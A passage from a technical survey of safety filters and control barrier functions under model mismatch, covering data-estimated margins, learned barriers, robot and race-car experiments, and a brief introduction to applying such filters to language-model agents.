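The earlier filter, which keeps five standard deviations of Gaussian noise between the car and the boundary at each step, has a failure risk of about 1% per hour. If the real noise is 10% larger than the model assumes, the margin is only about 4.5 actual standard deviations and the hourly risk is about 9%. If the noise is 20% larger, the risk is about 43%. Even in the last case, the filter fails on fewer than one in 60,000 steps, so a short test would probably not reveal the difference.

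A small mismatch between the model and the real system becomes a problem over a long task when it adds some risk of lasting harm at every step, and that added risk multiplied by the number of steps is comparable to the total risk the designers can accept. The task's length does not matter if the error has a known hard limit that stays valid throughout, and the filter always has an action that keeps the system safe for any error within that limit.

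The error limit must apply to the total error at each moment. A robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns may add at most 1 mm of error per step, but if it takes ten steps per second and the errors all point the same way, it will be 36 m off after an hour. Recognising a landmark every few minutes would keep the total error within a limit. A limit can also stop being valid, for example if brake pads wear beyond the worst case the designers considered.

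### Safe but unfinished

A filter can meet every safety bound in this section by keeping the machine still. If a car's policy keeps outputting a command to drive on, and the filter keeps blocking it because of a parked van, the car stays safe but never reaches its destination.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that robot arms following a fixed plan tended to jitter in front of an obstacle without finishing the task. In a stacking task, the safety filter reliably kept the robot to the right block order, but the robot often failed to complete the stack. The filter also sometimes caused a collision when two obstacles stood close together, by steering the arm away from one and into the other.

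Repeated risk also lowers the chance of finishing a task. If a task has 50 stages and the filter has a 2% chance of permanently blocking the robot at each one, the robot finishes only 36% of the time. A wider safety margin may reduce collisions but make permanent blocking more likely. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, argues that halting is not enough when the current stage has become impossible. The robot then needs a new plan, human help or a way back to a state from which it can continue. The survey also notes that small early errors may surface only much later. For example, a robot that grips a jug badly may carry it without trouble but drop it when it starts to pour.

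Safety and task completion do not always conflict. In *WAtcher* (2026), a filter that predicts the results of a robot's proposed actions reduced the share of hazardous trials from 21.3% to 6.3% in uncluttered simulated scenes, and the robot still completed more than 80% of its tasks. However, the tasks were short, such as stacking two blocks, so the filter had few chances to get stuck.

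## Guarantees estimated from data, and what happens when the data change

The proofs for CBF filters assume a limit on the model error, which engineers can estimate from measurements if they don't know it. A *Gaussian process* uses the measurements to predict a curve with an uncertainty band around it, *conformal prediction* takes a quantile of past errors, and *e-values* measure the accumulated evidence that a margin is large enough. Each method replaces the assumed error limit with assumptions about the data.

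### A band around a predicted curve

Suppose engineers want to know how far the car's full braking differs from the model's 8 m/s² at each speed. A Gaussian process starts with a typical size for the difference, say 1 m/s², and a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the differences at two speeds resemble each other. A common kernel sets the correlation between speeds v and v′ to

k = exp(−(v − v′)²/(2ℓ²))

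where ℓ determines how quickly the resemblance fades. After one exact measurement at 10 m/s, the standard deviation at another speed is √(1 − k²). With ℓ = 5 m/s, the uncertainty at 12 m/s drops to 0.38 m/s², but at 20 m/s it is still 0.99. With ℓ = 20 m/s, the same measurement cuts the uncertainty at 20 m/s to 0.47. The difference comes entirely from the choice of ℓ.

The formula for the standard deviation does not include the measured value. Unless the engineers refit the kernel, a surprising measurement therefore moves the curve but leaves the band as narrow as an expected measurement would.

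To get a guarantee, designers make the band β standard deviations wide on each side. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use the largest value over the state variables of

β = B + s·√(2(I + 1 + ln(n/δ)))

where s is the size of the measurement noise, I is the most information that the measurements could have provided, n is the number of state variables, and δ is the permitted chance that the band misses the truth. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of the unknown function, a number that is large for functions with sharp bends. The designer must know B in advance, because measurements can refute such a limit but, as with the slope of the train track, cannot confirm it.

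The filter then requires the lower end of the band for ḣ to satisfy the CBF condition. Far from any data, the band can be so wide that no action passes. Most methods then switch to a backup controller. Capone and colleagues instead take the action with the highest upper end, hold it briefly and add the resulting measurement to the data. If the action doesn't help, the measurement corrects the model's estimate of its effect. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the filter has a solution again before the system reaches the boundary. This requires a valid band, frequent enough measurements, a start well inside the safe set, and an action in every state that satisfies the true condition with some margin. A car 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is too close to try even one action that might turn out to be wrong. The method worked in simulations of cruise control and of a quadcopter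 that started with no data.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) build a shield that learns the system's dynamics while the policy trains. Before each action, the shield predicts where the system would go if it took that action and then followed a simple backup controller. The shield permits the action only if the region of likely states stays inside the safe set and ends in a smaller region that the system never leaves under the backup controller. The designers have to supply the backup controller and this smaller region.

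The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process is *calibrated*, meaning that its actual errors match its stated uncertainty with high probability. It isn't calibrated early in training, and the learning curves show temporary safety violations. By the end of training, the shielded system had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. On a real machine, the early violations would matter most because they happen while the machine is still collecting the data on which the guarantee depends.

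*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar band to an expected-cost budget. The learner adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost and a penalty for model uncertainty, and switches to a cautious policy when the total would reach the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and the predicted cost of taking an action and then following the cautious policy is 3. The learner may take the action only if the penalty is below 1. The proof requires a known B, Gaussian noise, known limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs change, and a cautious policy that is safe under every model the initial knowledge allows. In the experiments, neural networks model the dynamics, so the stated uncertainty has to be checked by testing.

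### A quantile of past errors

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the unknown function. Suppose engineers record 99 braking steps and note how far h fell below its predicted value in each. To get a margin that fails 5% of the time, they sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is one of the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

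This argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the 100 errors carries no information. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and for a particular set of 99 errors, the true failure rate is typically between 3% and 7%.

Suppose the next error comes from a distribution at total variation distance τ from the old one. No event's probability changes by more than τ, so the error stays within the margin with probability at least 95% − τ. The probability can fall to this bound. For example, suppose the 10% of steps that used to have the smallest errors now have errors larger than any under the old conditions, which makes τ 10%. Practically all of those steps used to stay within the margin and now none do, so coverage drops to 85%.

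Engineers who know τ can choose a higher quantile. For τ = 3%, they take the 98th smallest error. But 99 errors support at most 99% coverage, so this correction works only up to τ = 4%. Engineers usually don't know τ, and estimating it requires data from the new conditions.

These figures are for a single prediction. At ten steps a second and a 5% failure rate, the error exceeds the margin about 1,800 times an hour. To cover a whole trip, engineers can record 99 trips and use the largest error from each. However, a shift of 0.1% per step can grow to a total variation distance of 63% over 1,000 steps, which reduces the guaranteed coverage to 32%.

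Adaptive versions of conformal prediction do not assume exchangeability. One version raises the margin after each step that exceeds it and lowers it after every other step. For a 5% target, each rise is 19 times as large as each fall, so the two balance only if about one step in twenty exceeds the margin. This gives the right average in the long run but does not constrain when the failures happen. A car that exceeded its margin on every step during three minutes on ice, and at no other time, would still average 5% over the hour.

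### How a filter changes its own data

In a controlled system, the filter itself can cause the shift. Suppose worn pads reduce braking by 10% at every level, and the engineers collect their 99 errors on trips where the car never brakes harder than 3 m/s². The shortfall on those trips is at most 0.3 m/s², so they set a small margin. The car can then approach obstacles more closely and brake later, at up to 8 m/s², where the shortfall is 0.8 m/s², nearly three times as large as any in the data. The brakes have not changed, but with the new margin the car brakes harder than it did when the data were collected.

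A policy that keeps learning causes the same problem every time it changes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the filter, label the new states as safe or unsafe, retrain, and repeat until the training states match those the filter produces. This requires running the system with an unfinished filter, and some of those runs may be dangerous.

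### Evidence that can be checked at any time

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, avoid a separate calibration set by learning the margin while the system runs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a large margin c_max that is known to be sufficient.
2. After each step, calculate the *barrier loss*, the amount by which the real h fell below its predicted value, or zero if it didn't.
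3. For each smaller candidate margin c, update a score that measures the evidence that c is sufficient.
4. Certify c when its score reaches 1/δ.
5. Use the smallest certified margin that still passes a check on how much conditions have changed.

The filter tightens the usual condition on the predicted next h by the margin, so the real next h meets the original condition whenever the barrier loss is no larger than the margin. The *exceedance risk* is the probability that the next loss will be larger than the margin, given everything known when the filter acts.

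Each score starts at 1 and tests the hypothesis that the exceedance risk is at least α at every step. In an example by Trakas and colleagues, α is 10%, and the score is multiplied by 1.05 after a step without an exceedance and by 0.55 after an exceedance. If the risk is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the score stays the same on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Engineers can therefore check the score after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking and stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of trials.

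The score takes 62 steps without an exceedance to reach 20, and each exceedance adds about 12 more. Larger factors speed this up, and with the largest permitted factor, 1/0.9, the score reaches 20 after 29 steps without an exceedance, as many as a fixed-size test would need. But with that factor, a single exceedance reduces the score to zero permanently. Trakas and colleagues average the scores from several factors so that they don't have to pick one. They also prove that one threshold works for all candidate margins at once, because a larger margin always scores at least as high as a smaller one.

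The test does not require the steps to be independent or the conditions to stay the same, but its guarantee is correspondingly weak. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified margin had an exceedance risk below α at some moment during its test, though that moment may be long past. In an illustrative simulation with changing stock prices, the risk for one certified margin later rose above α again.

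To use an earlier certificate, the method needs a known limit on how much the risk can have risen since the certificate was issued. That limit grows with the changes in the state and the action and with the possible drift of the disturbances. If the test used α = 25% and the designers accept a risk of 30%, the filter may use the margin only while the limit is at most five percentage points. Otherwise it needs a newer certificate or returns to c_max. The guarantee assumes that c_max is never exceeded and always leaves a permitted action, and that the risk cannot rise by more than the stated limit. The online data do not establish either assumption. If both hold, the exceedance risk stays at or below 30% at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

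In simulations of a robot driving through a maze, the best version of the method roughly halved the average margin and shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. Its estimated exceedance risk never rose above 30% in 200 runs, and the robot never touched an obstacle. Two adaptive conformal methods with a 30% target exceeded that risk at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. However, the simulated disturbances were designed to satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, so the runs support the theorem but don't show that a real robot would meet those conditions.

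Trakas and colleagues also tested the filter with the limit on rising risk set too low. Halving the limit did no visible harm. Setting it to zero pushed the risk above 30% in 5.5% of maze runs and 16% of corridor runs. When the permitted drift was ten times faster, the filter with the correct limit used c_max almost all the time, so it was safe but gained nothing from its data. With the limit set to zero, the filter exceeded the permitted risk in 12% of maze runs and 20% of corridor runs.

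A risk of 30% per step is also far too high for a useful guarantee over a whole trip. For the settings in the maze test, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The real risk was much lower, because h can fall faster than permitted (an exceedance) without the robot leaving the safe set. A stricter risk limit takes much more data. At ten steps a second, keeping the total risk below 1% over an hour requires a risk of about 2.8 in ten million per step. Certifying this at 95% confidence would take about 10.7 million steps without an exceedance, or 12 days of testing, and the risk must not rise by more than a similarly tiny amount between testing and deployment.

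### Barrier functions learned from recorded trips

The methods so far estimate a model's error but leave designers to choose the barrier function h. For complicated systems, researchers also train a neural network to represent h, using recorded states labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes the network's output above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones, and towards satisfying the CBF condition along the recorded trips. Training does not directly constrain the output at states outside the recorded data.

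Such a filter can be wrong far from its data without giving any warning. Suppose the recorded speeds run from 8 to 16 m/s, where the true stopping distance v²/16 grows from 4 m to 16 m. A straight line through these two points, 1.5v − 8, fits well and slightly overestimates the stopping distance in between, giving 10 m instead of 9 m at 12 m/s. At 30 m/s it gives 37 m, but the car needs 56 m. With an obstacle 45 m away, the learned h is therefore 8 m, which implies that the car can stop in time, but it will hit the obstacle at 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) even under full braking. A neural network can extrapolate in the same way, and its output has no error bar to show this.

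Some earlier methods prove that a learned barrier function is correct. As Tabbara and Sibai point out, these proofs limit how sharply the functions can change and assume that the data cover the whole region where the system will operate. Dense coverage quickly becomes impossible as the number of state variables grows. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion points.

Tabbara and Sibai's method makes training more conservative. At each safe recorded state, it samples random actions, predicts the next states with a learned model, and adds a training term that lowers the network's output at those predicted states, especially where it is highest. The other training terms keep the output high at recorded safe states, so states that appear only in the predictions end up with lower values, and the filter avoids them as it would unsafe states. The added term covers only states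 that the learned model places one step from the data, so the network still has to extrapolate further out. They offer no formal guarantee.

In their simulated swimming task with a speed limit, the average safety cost over five controllers was 1.49 with no filter, 2.34 with an ordinary learned filter and 0.59 with the conservative filter. They suggest that a larger distribution shift in this task may explain the ordinary filter's poor result, but they did not test that explanation separately.

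In another task, the filter had to steer around an obstacle using small overhead images. A network compressed each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, which both the barrier function and the learned dynamics used. Averaged over three controllers, the ordinary filter had collisions in 14% of runs and the conservative one in 1.3%, and the conservative filter also reached the goal more often (79% against 60%). Compressing the images adds another way for the filter to fail. If the network was trained on no images of cyclists, it may produce nearly the same numbers for a road with a cyclist as for an empty one. The filter would then treat the scene as familiar, so making it more cautious about unfamiliar latent states would not help.

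### Staying near familiar states

Another approach treats unfamiliarity itself as the thing to avoid. A *density model* estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the training data, and a simple filter blocks combinations below a cutoff. But this filter looks only at the present step. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains how a *Lyapunov density model* looks further ahead. It starts with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a), where P is the data density, and repeatedly replaces it with

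G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state. Once G stops changing, it gives the highest data density that the system can stay above from then on.

Suppose the cutoff is a density of 0.1. Turning left has a density of 0.3 and leads to a road with a density of 0.2, whose only exit has a density of 0.01. The simple filter permits the turn and the road, but then blocks the exit and leaves no permitted action. The Lyapunov density model gives the turn a value corresponding to 0.01 and blocks it at the start, much as a shield works backwards from forbidden states.

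The guarantee is exact only if the true data density and dynamics are known. In practice, a network learns G from the same limited data, so its estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kang reports that a weaker guarantee still holds despite such errors, and that how much weaker it is depends on their size. In tests that included a hopping robot, a simulated lunar lander and glucose control, the learned version outperformed density models limited to one step ahead.

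The cutoff determines how much the system can do. In Kang's hopping task, the robot fell over when the cutoff was low, because the controller exploited errors in its model, and stood still when the cutoff was high. It hopped to its target only at values in between. Avoiding unfamiliar states can block a task because the route to the goal may pass through states missing from the data. For example, a car with data only from open roads might stop in front of tunnels.

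The safest action may be rare in the training data. If drivers braked fully only once in 10,000 stops, a density filter may block emergency braking as too unfamiliar. Conversely, if recorded trips often ended in scraped bumpers, those scrapes are familiar, and the filter needs a separate rule to prevent them.

Mislabelled training states can also produce a poor filter. One method in Tabbara and Sibai's comparison generates states by taking actions that are rare in the data, then trains its filter to treat those states as unsafe. In a simple navigation task, many of them overlapped with safe recorded states. With the resulting filter, the agent reached the goal in only 5.8% of runs on average and still had collisions in 34.5%.

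Uncertainty estimates can keep a system from doing its task even when it stays in familiar conditions. In Goodall and Belardinelli's test on a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield overrode the policy at all 1,000 steps. The robot never fell and earned 1,000 points, exactly the bonus for staying upright, so it apparently gained nothing from moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region in which they could verify it. More data about the robot's motion would not by itself enlarge that region.

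## Experiments in simulation and on robots

Researchers test the effects of model mismatch by designing a controller or a safety filter on one model, running it on a system that differs from that model, and comparing its constraint violations with those of an unprotected controller. In a simulator, they choose the difference. For example, they can reduce the road's friction by 15%, change nothing else, and drive the same course with and without the filter. Such a test covers only the differences they thought of. Trials on a real robot can expose errors the designers overlooked, but these trials are few and short, and the experimenters usually can't say how large the mismatch was.

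### Altered bodies in simulation

Mankowitz and colleagues tested their robust constrained methods in 2020 and knew of no earlier study of how changed dynamics affect whether a learned policy satisfies its constraints. They took ordinary constrained policies that stayed within their constraint limits on ten simulated tasks, then altered the simulated systems, for example by lengthening the pole a cart balances or the torso of a walking figure. The more a system differed from the original, the less reward the policies earned and the more they exceeded their limits.

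The main comparison used six tasks, with episodes of 1,000 steps. In one, a cart swings a pole upright under a limit related to its speed, and the pole's length is altered. The robust methods were trained with three altered lengths, and the test used nine others. The other tasks followed the same pattern, with ten test values for the four-legged robot. The measure is *overshoot*, the amount by which the average cost over an episode exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The table gives averages over all tasks, all test values and five training runs, for two underlying learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO.

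| Worst case considered for | Overshoot, D4PG | Overshoot, DMPO | Reward, D4PG | Reward, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.18 | 0.19 | 673 | 599 |
| reward only | 0.17 | 0.19 | 708 | 686 |
| cost only (RC) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 684 | 674 |
| reward and cost (R3C) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 734 | 752 |

Considering the worst-case cost removed almost half of the overshoot, while considering only the worst-case reward barely reduced it. A policy that performs well on altered bodies is therefore not necessarily safe on them.

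The remaining overshoot is large. In the four tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues describe in detail, the limit on average cost is 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 brings the cost to about twice the limit. R3C therefore reduced violations but did not enforce the limit. It was also too cautious in places. When the researchers altered the walking figure's thighs, the cost stayed far below the limit, which suggests that R3C gave up reward for an unnecessary safety margin.

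The training procedure may explain the remaining violations. The learner acts only in the unaltered simulator. At each step, it also receives the next state that each altered simulator would produce, but it never runs a whole episode in any of them. A longer pole that swings slightly further on every step can therefore reach states that the learner never visited. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may not meet its constraint in the altered simulators.

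In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested their robust constrained policy optimisation on much smaller problems. Three of them have finitely many states: a gambler placing bets, a walk along a chain of states, and a crossing of a frozen lake. Each of these sets a minimum for an expected total instead of a maximum for cost, and each method ran five times. In the gambling and frozen-lake problems, the robust method met the constraint while a comparable method that ignores mismatch violated it. On the chain, every method met the constraint, including one that ignores the constraint, so that test does not show which methods are safer. The robust method earned more reward on the chain than the one that ignores mismatch.

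In a larger task, a simulated point robot gathered objects under a safety constraint while Gaussian noise perturbed the simulation. The robust policy met its constraint and earned much more reward than two non-robust policies. It is unclear how far this result extends to a persistent fault such as worn brakes.

### Errors missing from the training simulators

In the R3C tests, the learner had trained on other values of the quantity that later changed. The simulated tests by As and colleagues were harder because they also changed quantities that had stayed fixed throughout training. The table lists the main ones, with additive changes in the simulator's own units.

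| Task | Fixed in training | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | pole length | up to 0.25 shorter or longer |
| Two-legged walker | torso length | up to 0.75 shorter or longer |
| Four-legged runner | torso density | up to 300 lower or higher |
| | friction | up to 0.95 lower |
| Humanoid | knee-motor strength | up to 40 lower or higher |
| Point robot among hazards | damping | up to 40% lower |
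| | mass | up to 5% higher |
| Race car | simple steering model | model with tyre forces and motor dynamics |

Each method was trained five times on every task. Policies trained on a single simulator went over budget in all six tasks, and so did policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation. SPiDR, which adds the spread of the simulators' predictions to the cost, stayed within budget in all six. RAMU, an earlier robust method by Queeney and Benosman, did about as well as SPiDR on the cart, the walker, the runner and the humanoid. On the race car, only SPiDR stayed within budget.

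The race car is the most informative case, because no setting of the training simulator can reproduce the missing tyre forces. SPiDR's success there is slightly surprising, because it penalises differences between simulators' predictions, and all the simulators left out the same physics. One plausible explanation is that the predictions differed most for fast driving, where tyre forces also matter most. The penalty would then have made the car drive more slowly, reducing the effect of the missing physics. The same penalty might not have helped if the missing physics had mattered most at low speed, as with a motor that sticks.

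Another possible remedy is to randomise more widely. On the simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter in steps, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but ordinary domain randomisation still broke the constraint in the test. This method averages the cost over all the training simulators, so low costs on slow cars can offset high costs on fast ones.

In simulation, As and colleagues could also measure how much a policy's cost rose between training and test, which nobody can do in advance on a real robot. They compared this rise with the average penalty that SPiDR had added. The penalty was larger in all six tasks, so the spread was an adequate substitute for the unknown mismatch in these cases. For the humanoid, however, the two were almost equal, so a somewhat larger mismatch might have pushed the policy over budget. The estimate also needs enough simulators. In the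 three tasks where they varied the number, SPiDR always stayed within budget when it compared at least eight predictions per step, and this added little training time.

The simulated tests of Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive shields did not include changes in the environment's probabilities after training. Their method assumes a fixed environment, so success in these tests does not show that a shield would still work if those probabilities changed.

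### Trials on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues then transferred policies from simulation to two real machines. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. Each policy drove five times from roughly the same position. A motion-capture system tracked the car, which removed most of the sensing error that a car on a road would have.

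The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its legs can hit each other even when no joint has reached its limit, and a collision can damage the robot or make it fall. The cost was 1 for every step on which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. As and colleagues chose this cost because the robot measures its joint angles reliably. The cost is a proxy for collisions, so meeting the budget shows that a policy rarely bends the joints too far, but not that the legs never collide. They trained five policies for each setting of the penalty and tested each policy in ten walks, using the same command sequences for all policies.

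On both machines, ordinary domain randomisation produced policies that met the budget in simulation but went far over it in reality. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget in both settings. On the car, they also earned more reward, because the others drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, both kinds of policy lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to reality. The same pattern appeared on the Go1 with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

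On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without falling. This result is weak evidence about RAMU's worst-case reasoning, because RAMU had trained on a single simulator and SPiDR on many. As and colleagues give RAMU's single-simulator training as the main likely reason for the falls, and they suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomisation might work better.

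As and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy for an optimistic simulator, training with a smaller budget than the real one. The real race car still exceeded the limit after training with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint. They also point out that a smaller budget demands the same extra caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR's penalty is large only where the simulators disagree.

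They call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that the policies train without any data from the real machine. The strength of the penalty is a partial exception, because it is tuned on the real machine. They recommend starting with a penalty about the same size as the cost, testing the policy on the real machine, and then weakening the penalty until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first setting is strong enough, the first trial is safe and the later ones only recover lost performance. But the strength needed depends on how wrong the simulator is, which the designers have to judge beforehand. Once they have tuned the penalty on one car, good results on that car are weaker evidence about how the method will perform on the next one.

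The small number of trials also limits the conclusions. Even 50 independent walks without a fall would be compatible with a 6% chance of falling on each walk, and ten walks by the same policy are not fully independent. The five drives from one starting position mostly repeat a single situation. The trials are good evidence that domain randomisation can fail on real machines, because a few runs can reveal a large violation, but they are much weaker evidence that SPiDR's violations are rare.

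The same asymmetry applies to other hardware tests. A short flight was enough to show that the chattering of Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor was a real fault. Mestres and colleagues' humanoid and drone behaved well, but the tests do not show how much more mismatch their policies could have tolerated.

### A racing filter on a slippery track

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) tested a learned safety filter by changing one quantity at a time. Their simulated car has the parameters of F1TENTH, a small research race car, and drives along a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. A planner bases each action on 50 randomly sampled courses, and the filter corrects the action if necessary. At 4 m/s, a run takes about 12.5 seconds, or roughly 620 control steps.

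The filter uses one neural network to predict the car's motion and others to represent the barrier functions for obstacles and walls. To train the barrier networks, Vamsi and colleagues labelled a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, such as hard braking or a full-throttle swerve, keeps the car clear for 1.5 seconds. Under this rule, some states outside the obstacle are still unsafe, including 0.34% of those below 1 m/s and 4.37% of those above 4 m/s.

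The computer tries out these manoeuvres in the learned model of the car, so any error in the model also affects the labels. The barrier networks also make errors. With no margin, the obstacle network classified 1.70% of unsafe test states as safe. Vamsi and colleagues raised the margin until this figure reached zero. However, they labelled those test states using the same learned model, so the margin covers the network's mistakes but not a wrong friction value.

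They first tested the filter at the friction it had trained on, using 200 layouts generated after they had fixed every setting. At 4 m/s, the planner alone hit something or left the track on 12 layouts, while the filtered car never did. The number of completed runs hardly changed, from 168 to 169, because gains on some layouts offset losses on others. The filtered car finished 8 of the 12 layouts where the planner alone had failed, but on the other 188, completed runs fell from 168 to 161 (calculated from their counts) because the filtered car stalled more often.

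With zero failures in 200 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% per run. An hour of driving is as long as 288 of these runs, so at a 1.5% risk per run, the car would have a 99% chance of failing at least once. The real risk may be far lower, but the 200 runs cover only about 40 minutes of simulated driving, which is too little to establish that.

To test the effect of model mismatch, Vamsi and colleagues lowered the friction of the simulated track from 1.0 to 0.85 and then to 0.70 on 16 layouts, leaving the filter's networks unchanged. If friction limits sideways acceleration, the car's tightest turn at 4 m/s widens from a radius of 1.6 m to 1.9 m and then 2.3 m, a large increase on a track 4 m wide.

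| Friction | Layouts | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Finished, planner alone | Finished, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (as in training) | 200 | 12 | 0 | 168 | 169 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The planner alone became much less safe as friction fell, and the filter prevented most of the failures. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that mismatch degrades the planner but not the filter. This slightly overstates the result, since the filtered car finished fewer runs at a friction value of 0.70 than at 0.85 and had its first unsafe run at 0.70.

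Part of the filter's tolerance may come from a margin that the designers built in for another purpose. One of its conditions limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 80% of what the tyres can provide at a friction of 1.0. The tyres can still provide that much at a friction of 0.85 but not at 0.70, where the filter may command a turn that the car can't make. This explanation fits the pattern of failures, but a single failure can't confirm it.

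### How much 16 layouts can show

The planner alone and the filtered car drove the same layouts, so only layouts where one was safe and the other wasn't help to compare their safety. At the original friction, there were 12 such layouts, and the filtered car was the safe one in all of them. If the filter made no difference, each of these layouts would be equally likely to favour either car, and the probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

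Vamsi and colleagues report a probability of 0.07 at a friction of 0.70. If they used the same test, the filtered car drove safely on seven layouts where the planner alone failed, and its only failure was on a layout that the planner alone drove safely. If one of the planner's seven failures had been on that layout instead, the count would have been six to none in the filter's favour and the probability 0.03. At a friction of 0.85, the filter did better on three layouts and the planner on none. The same calculation gives 0.25, so that result could easily be luck.

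The filter probably helps, given the large difference at 0.70, but its failure rate on a slippery track remains very uncertain. One failure in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and none in 16 with up to 17%. Testing more layouts would narrow these ranges with little effort, since the simulator had already run 200 at the original friction. It would not show how the filter handles other faults, such as a delayed steering motor or an obstacle detected in the wrong place.

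### What the rise in slack means

The filter treats the limits on steering and acceleration as hard constraints, but it can relax the learned barrier conditions using penalised slack variables. At the original friction, it used slack on 0.16% of steps, or about one step per run. This rose to 1.4% at friction 0.85, or about nine steps per run, and was 1.0% at friction 0.70.

The rise probably occurs because a car with less grip runs wider, and so closer to obstacles, than the learned model predicts. The barrier condition may then require steering or acceleration to change faster than the actuators allow, in which case the program has to use slack. Vamsi and colleagues present this as the design working as intended, because the program had a solution at every step and never exceeded an actuator limit. However, the invariance proof does not cover steps that use slack.

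A log of slack use would give only a crude warning that the model no longer fits the car. Slack use was lower at a friction of 0.70 than at 0.85, although the only unsafe run with the filter happened at 0.70. The filter calculates slack from its own model, which still uses a friction of 1.0, so a command can satisfy the condition in the model without slack and be too weak for the real track.

High slack use doesn't always lead to a crash. In a separate test at the original friction, Vamsi and colleagues removed the limit on sideways acceleration and ran the car on the 12 layouts where the planner alone had failed. The filter used slack on 2.77% of steps, and the car left the learned safe set at least once. It never crashed, presumably because the safe set still had some margin.

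### When the filter causes the crash

Vamsi and colleagues also tested a conventional CBF filter on the same planner and the same 200 layouts. The filter used a *kinematic* model, in which the car goes where its wheels point, but the simulated car had tyres that lose grip and a motor that responds with a delay. At 3.5 m/s, the planner was unsafe on one layout without the filter and on 58 with it. At 4 m/s, adding the filter raised the number of unsafe layouts from 12 to 70 and reduced the number of finished runs from 168 to 55.

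A safety filter can thus make a fairly safe planner much more dangerous. Vamsi and colleagues blame the wrong model, because the filter's certificate applies to a car that doesn't slide. This probably explains much of the danger, but the experiment can't show how much, because the conventional and learned filters differed in their barrier functions as well as their models, and the conventional one, as a baseline, may have been tuned less carefully. A cleaner test would run one filter twice, changing only the car model.

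The learned filter can also fail in this way. For a simplified version with a single barrier condition, Vamsi and colleagues bound how far the filter's command can be from the command that perfect models would give. Part of the bound grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest influence that the command has on the barrier condition, so halving σ makes that part 16 times as large. The command loses its influence when the front tyres are already gripping as hard as they can, because turning the wheel further no longer turns the car more sharply.

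At 6 m/s, the effect of steering on the distance to the wall changes sign in the filter's calculation, and the filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues say that adding emergency manoeuvres or using a more accurate barrier function would not solve the problem. The filter considers only the next step, and they think it would need to plan several steps ahead. They have not yet tried it on a physical car.

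## Experiments with language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied safety filters and constrained training to *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model reads text, chooses an action such as a click or a command, reads the result and chooses again. The experiments described here took place in simulators, test environments and question sets, so all the harm in them is simulated.

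In control engineering terms, the language model is the controller and the software it operates is the system to be kept safe. The table compares the car with two agents from these experiments, one that shops online and one that edits files.

| | Car | Shopping agent | File agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | distance and speed | text of the web page and recent history | a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write |
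| Action | acceleration | a click on the page | a command such as read or delete |
| Dynamics | equations of motion | how the shop updates the cart | how the file system responds |
| Safe set | states from which the car can still stop | carts the agent can still bring under budget | states from which irreversible harm is unlikely enough |

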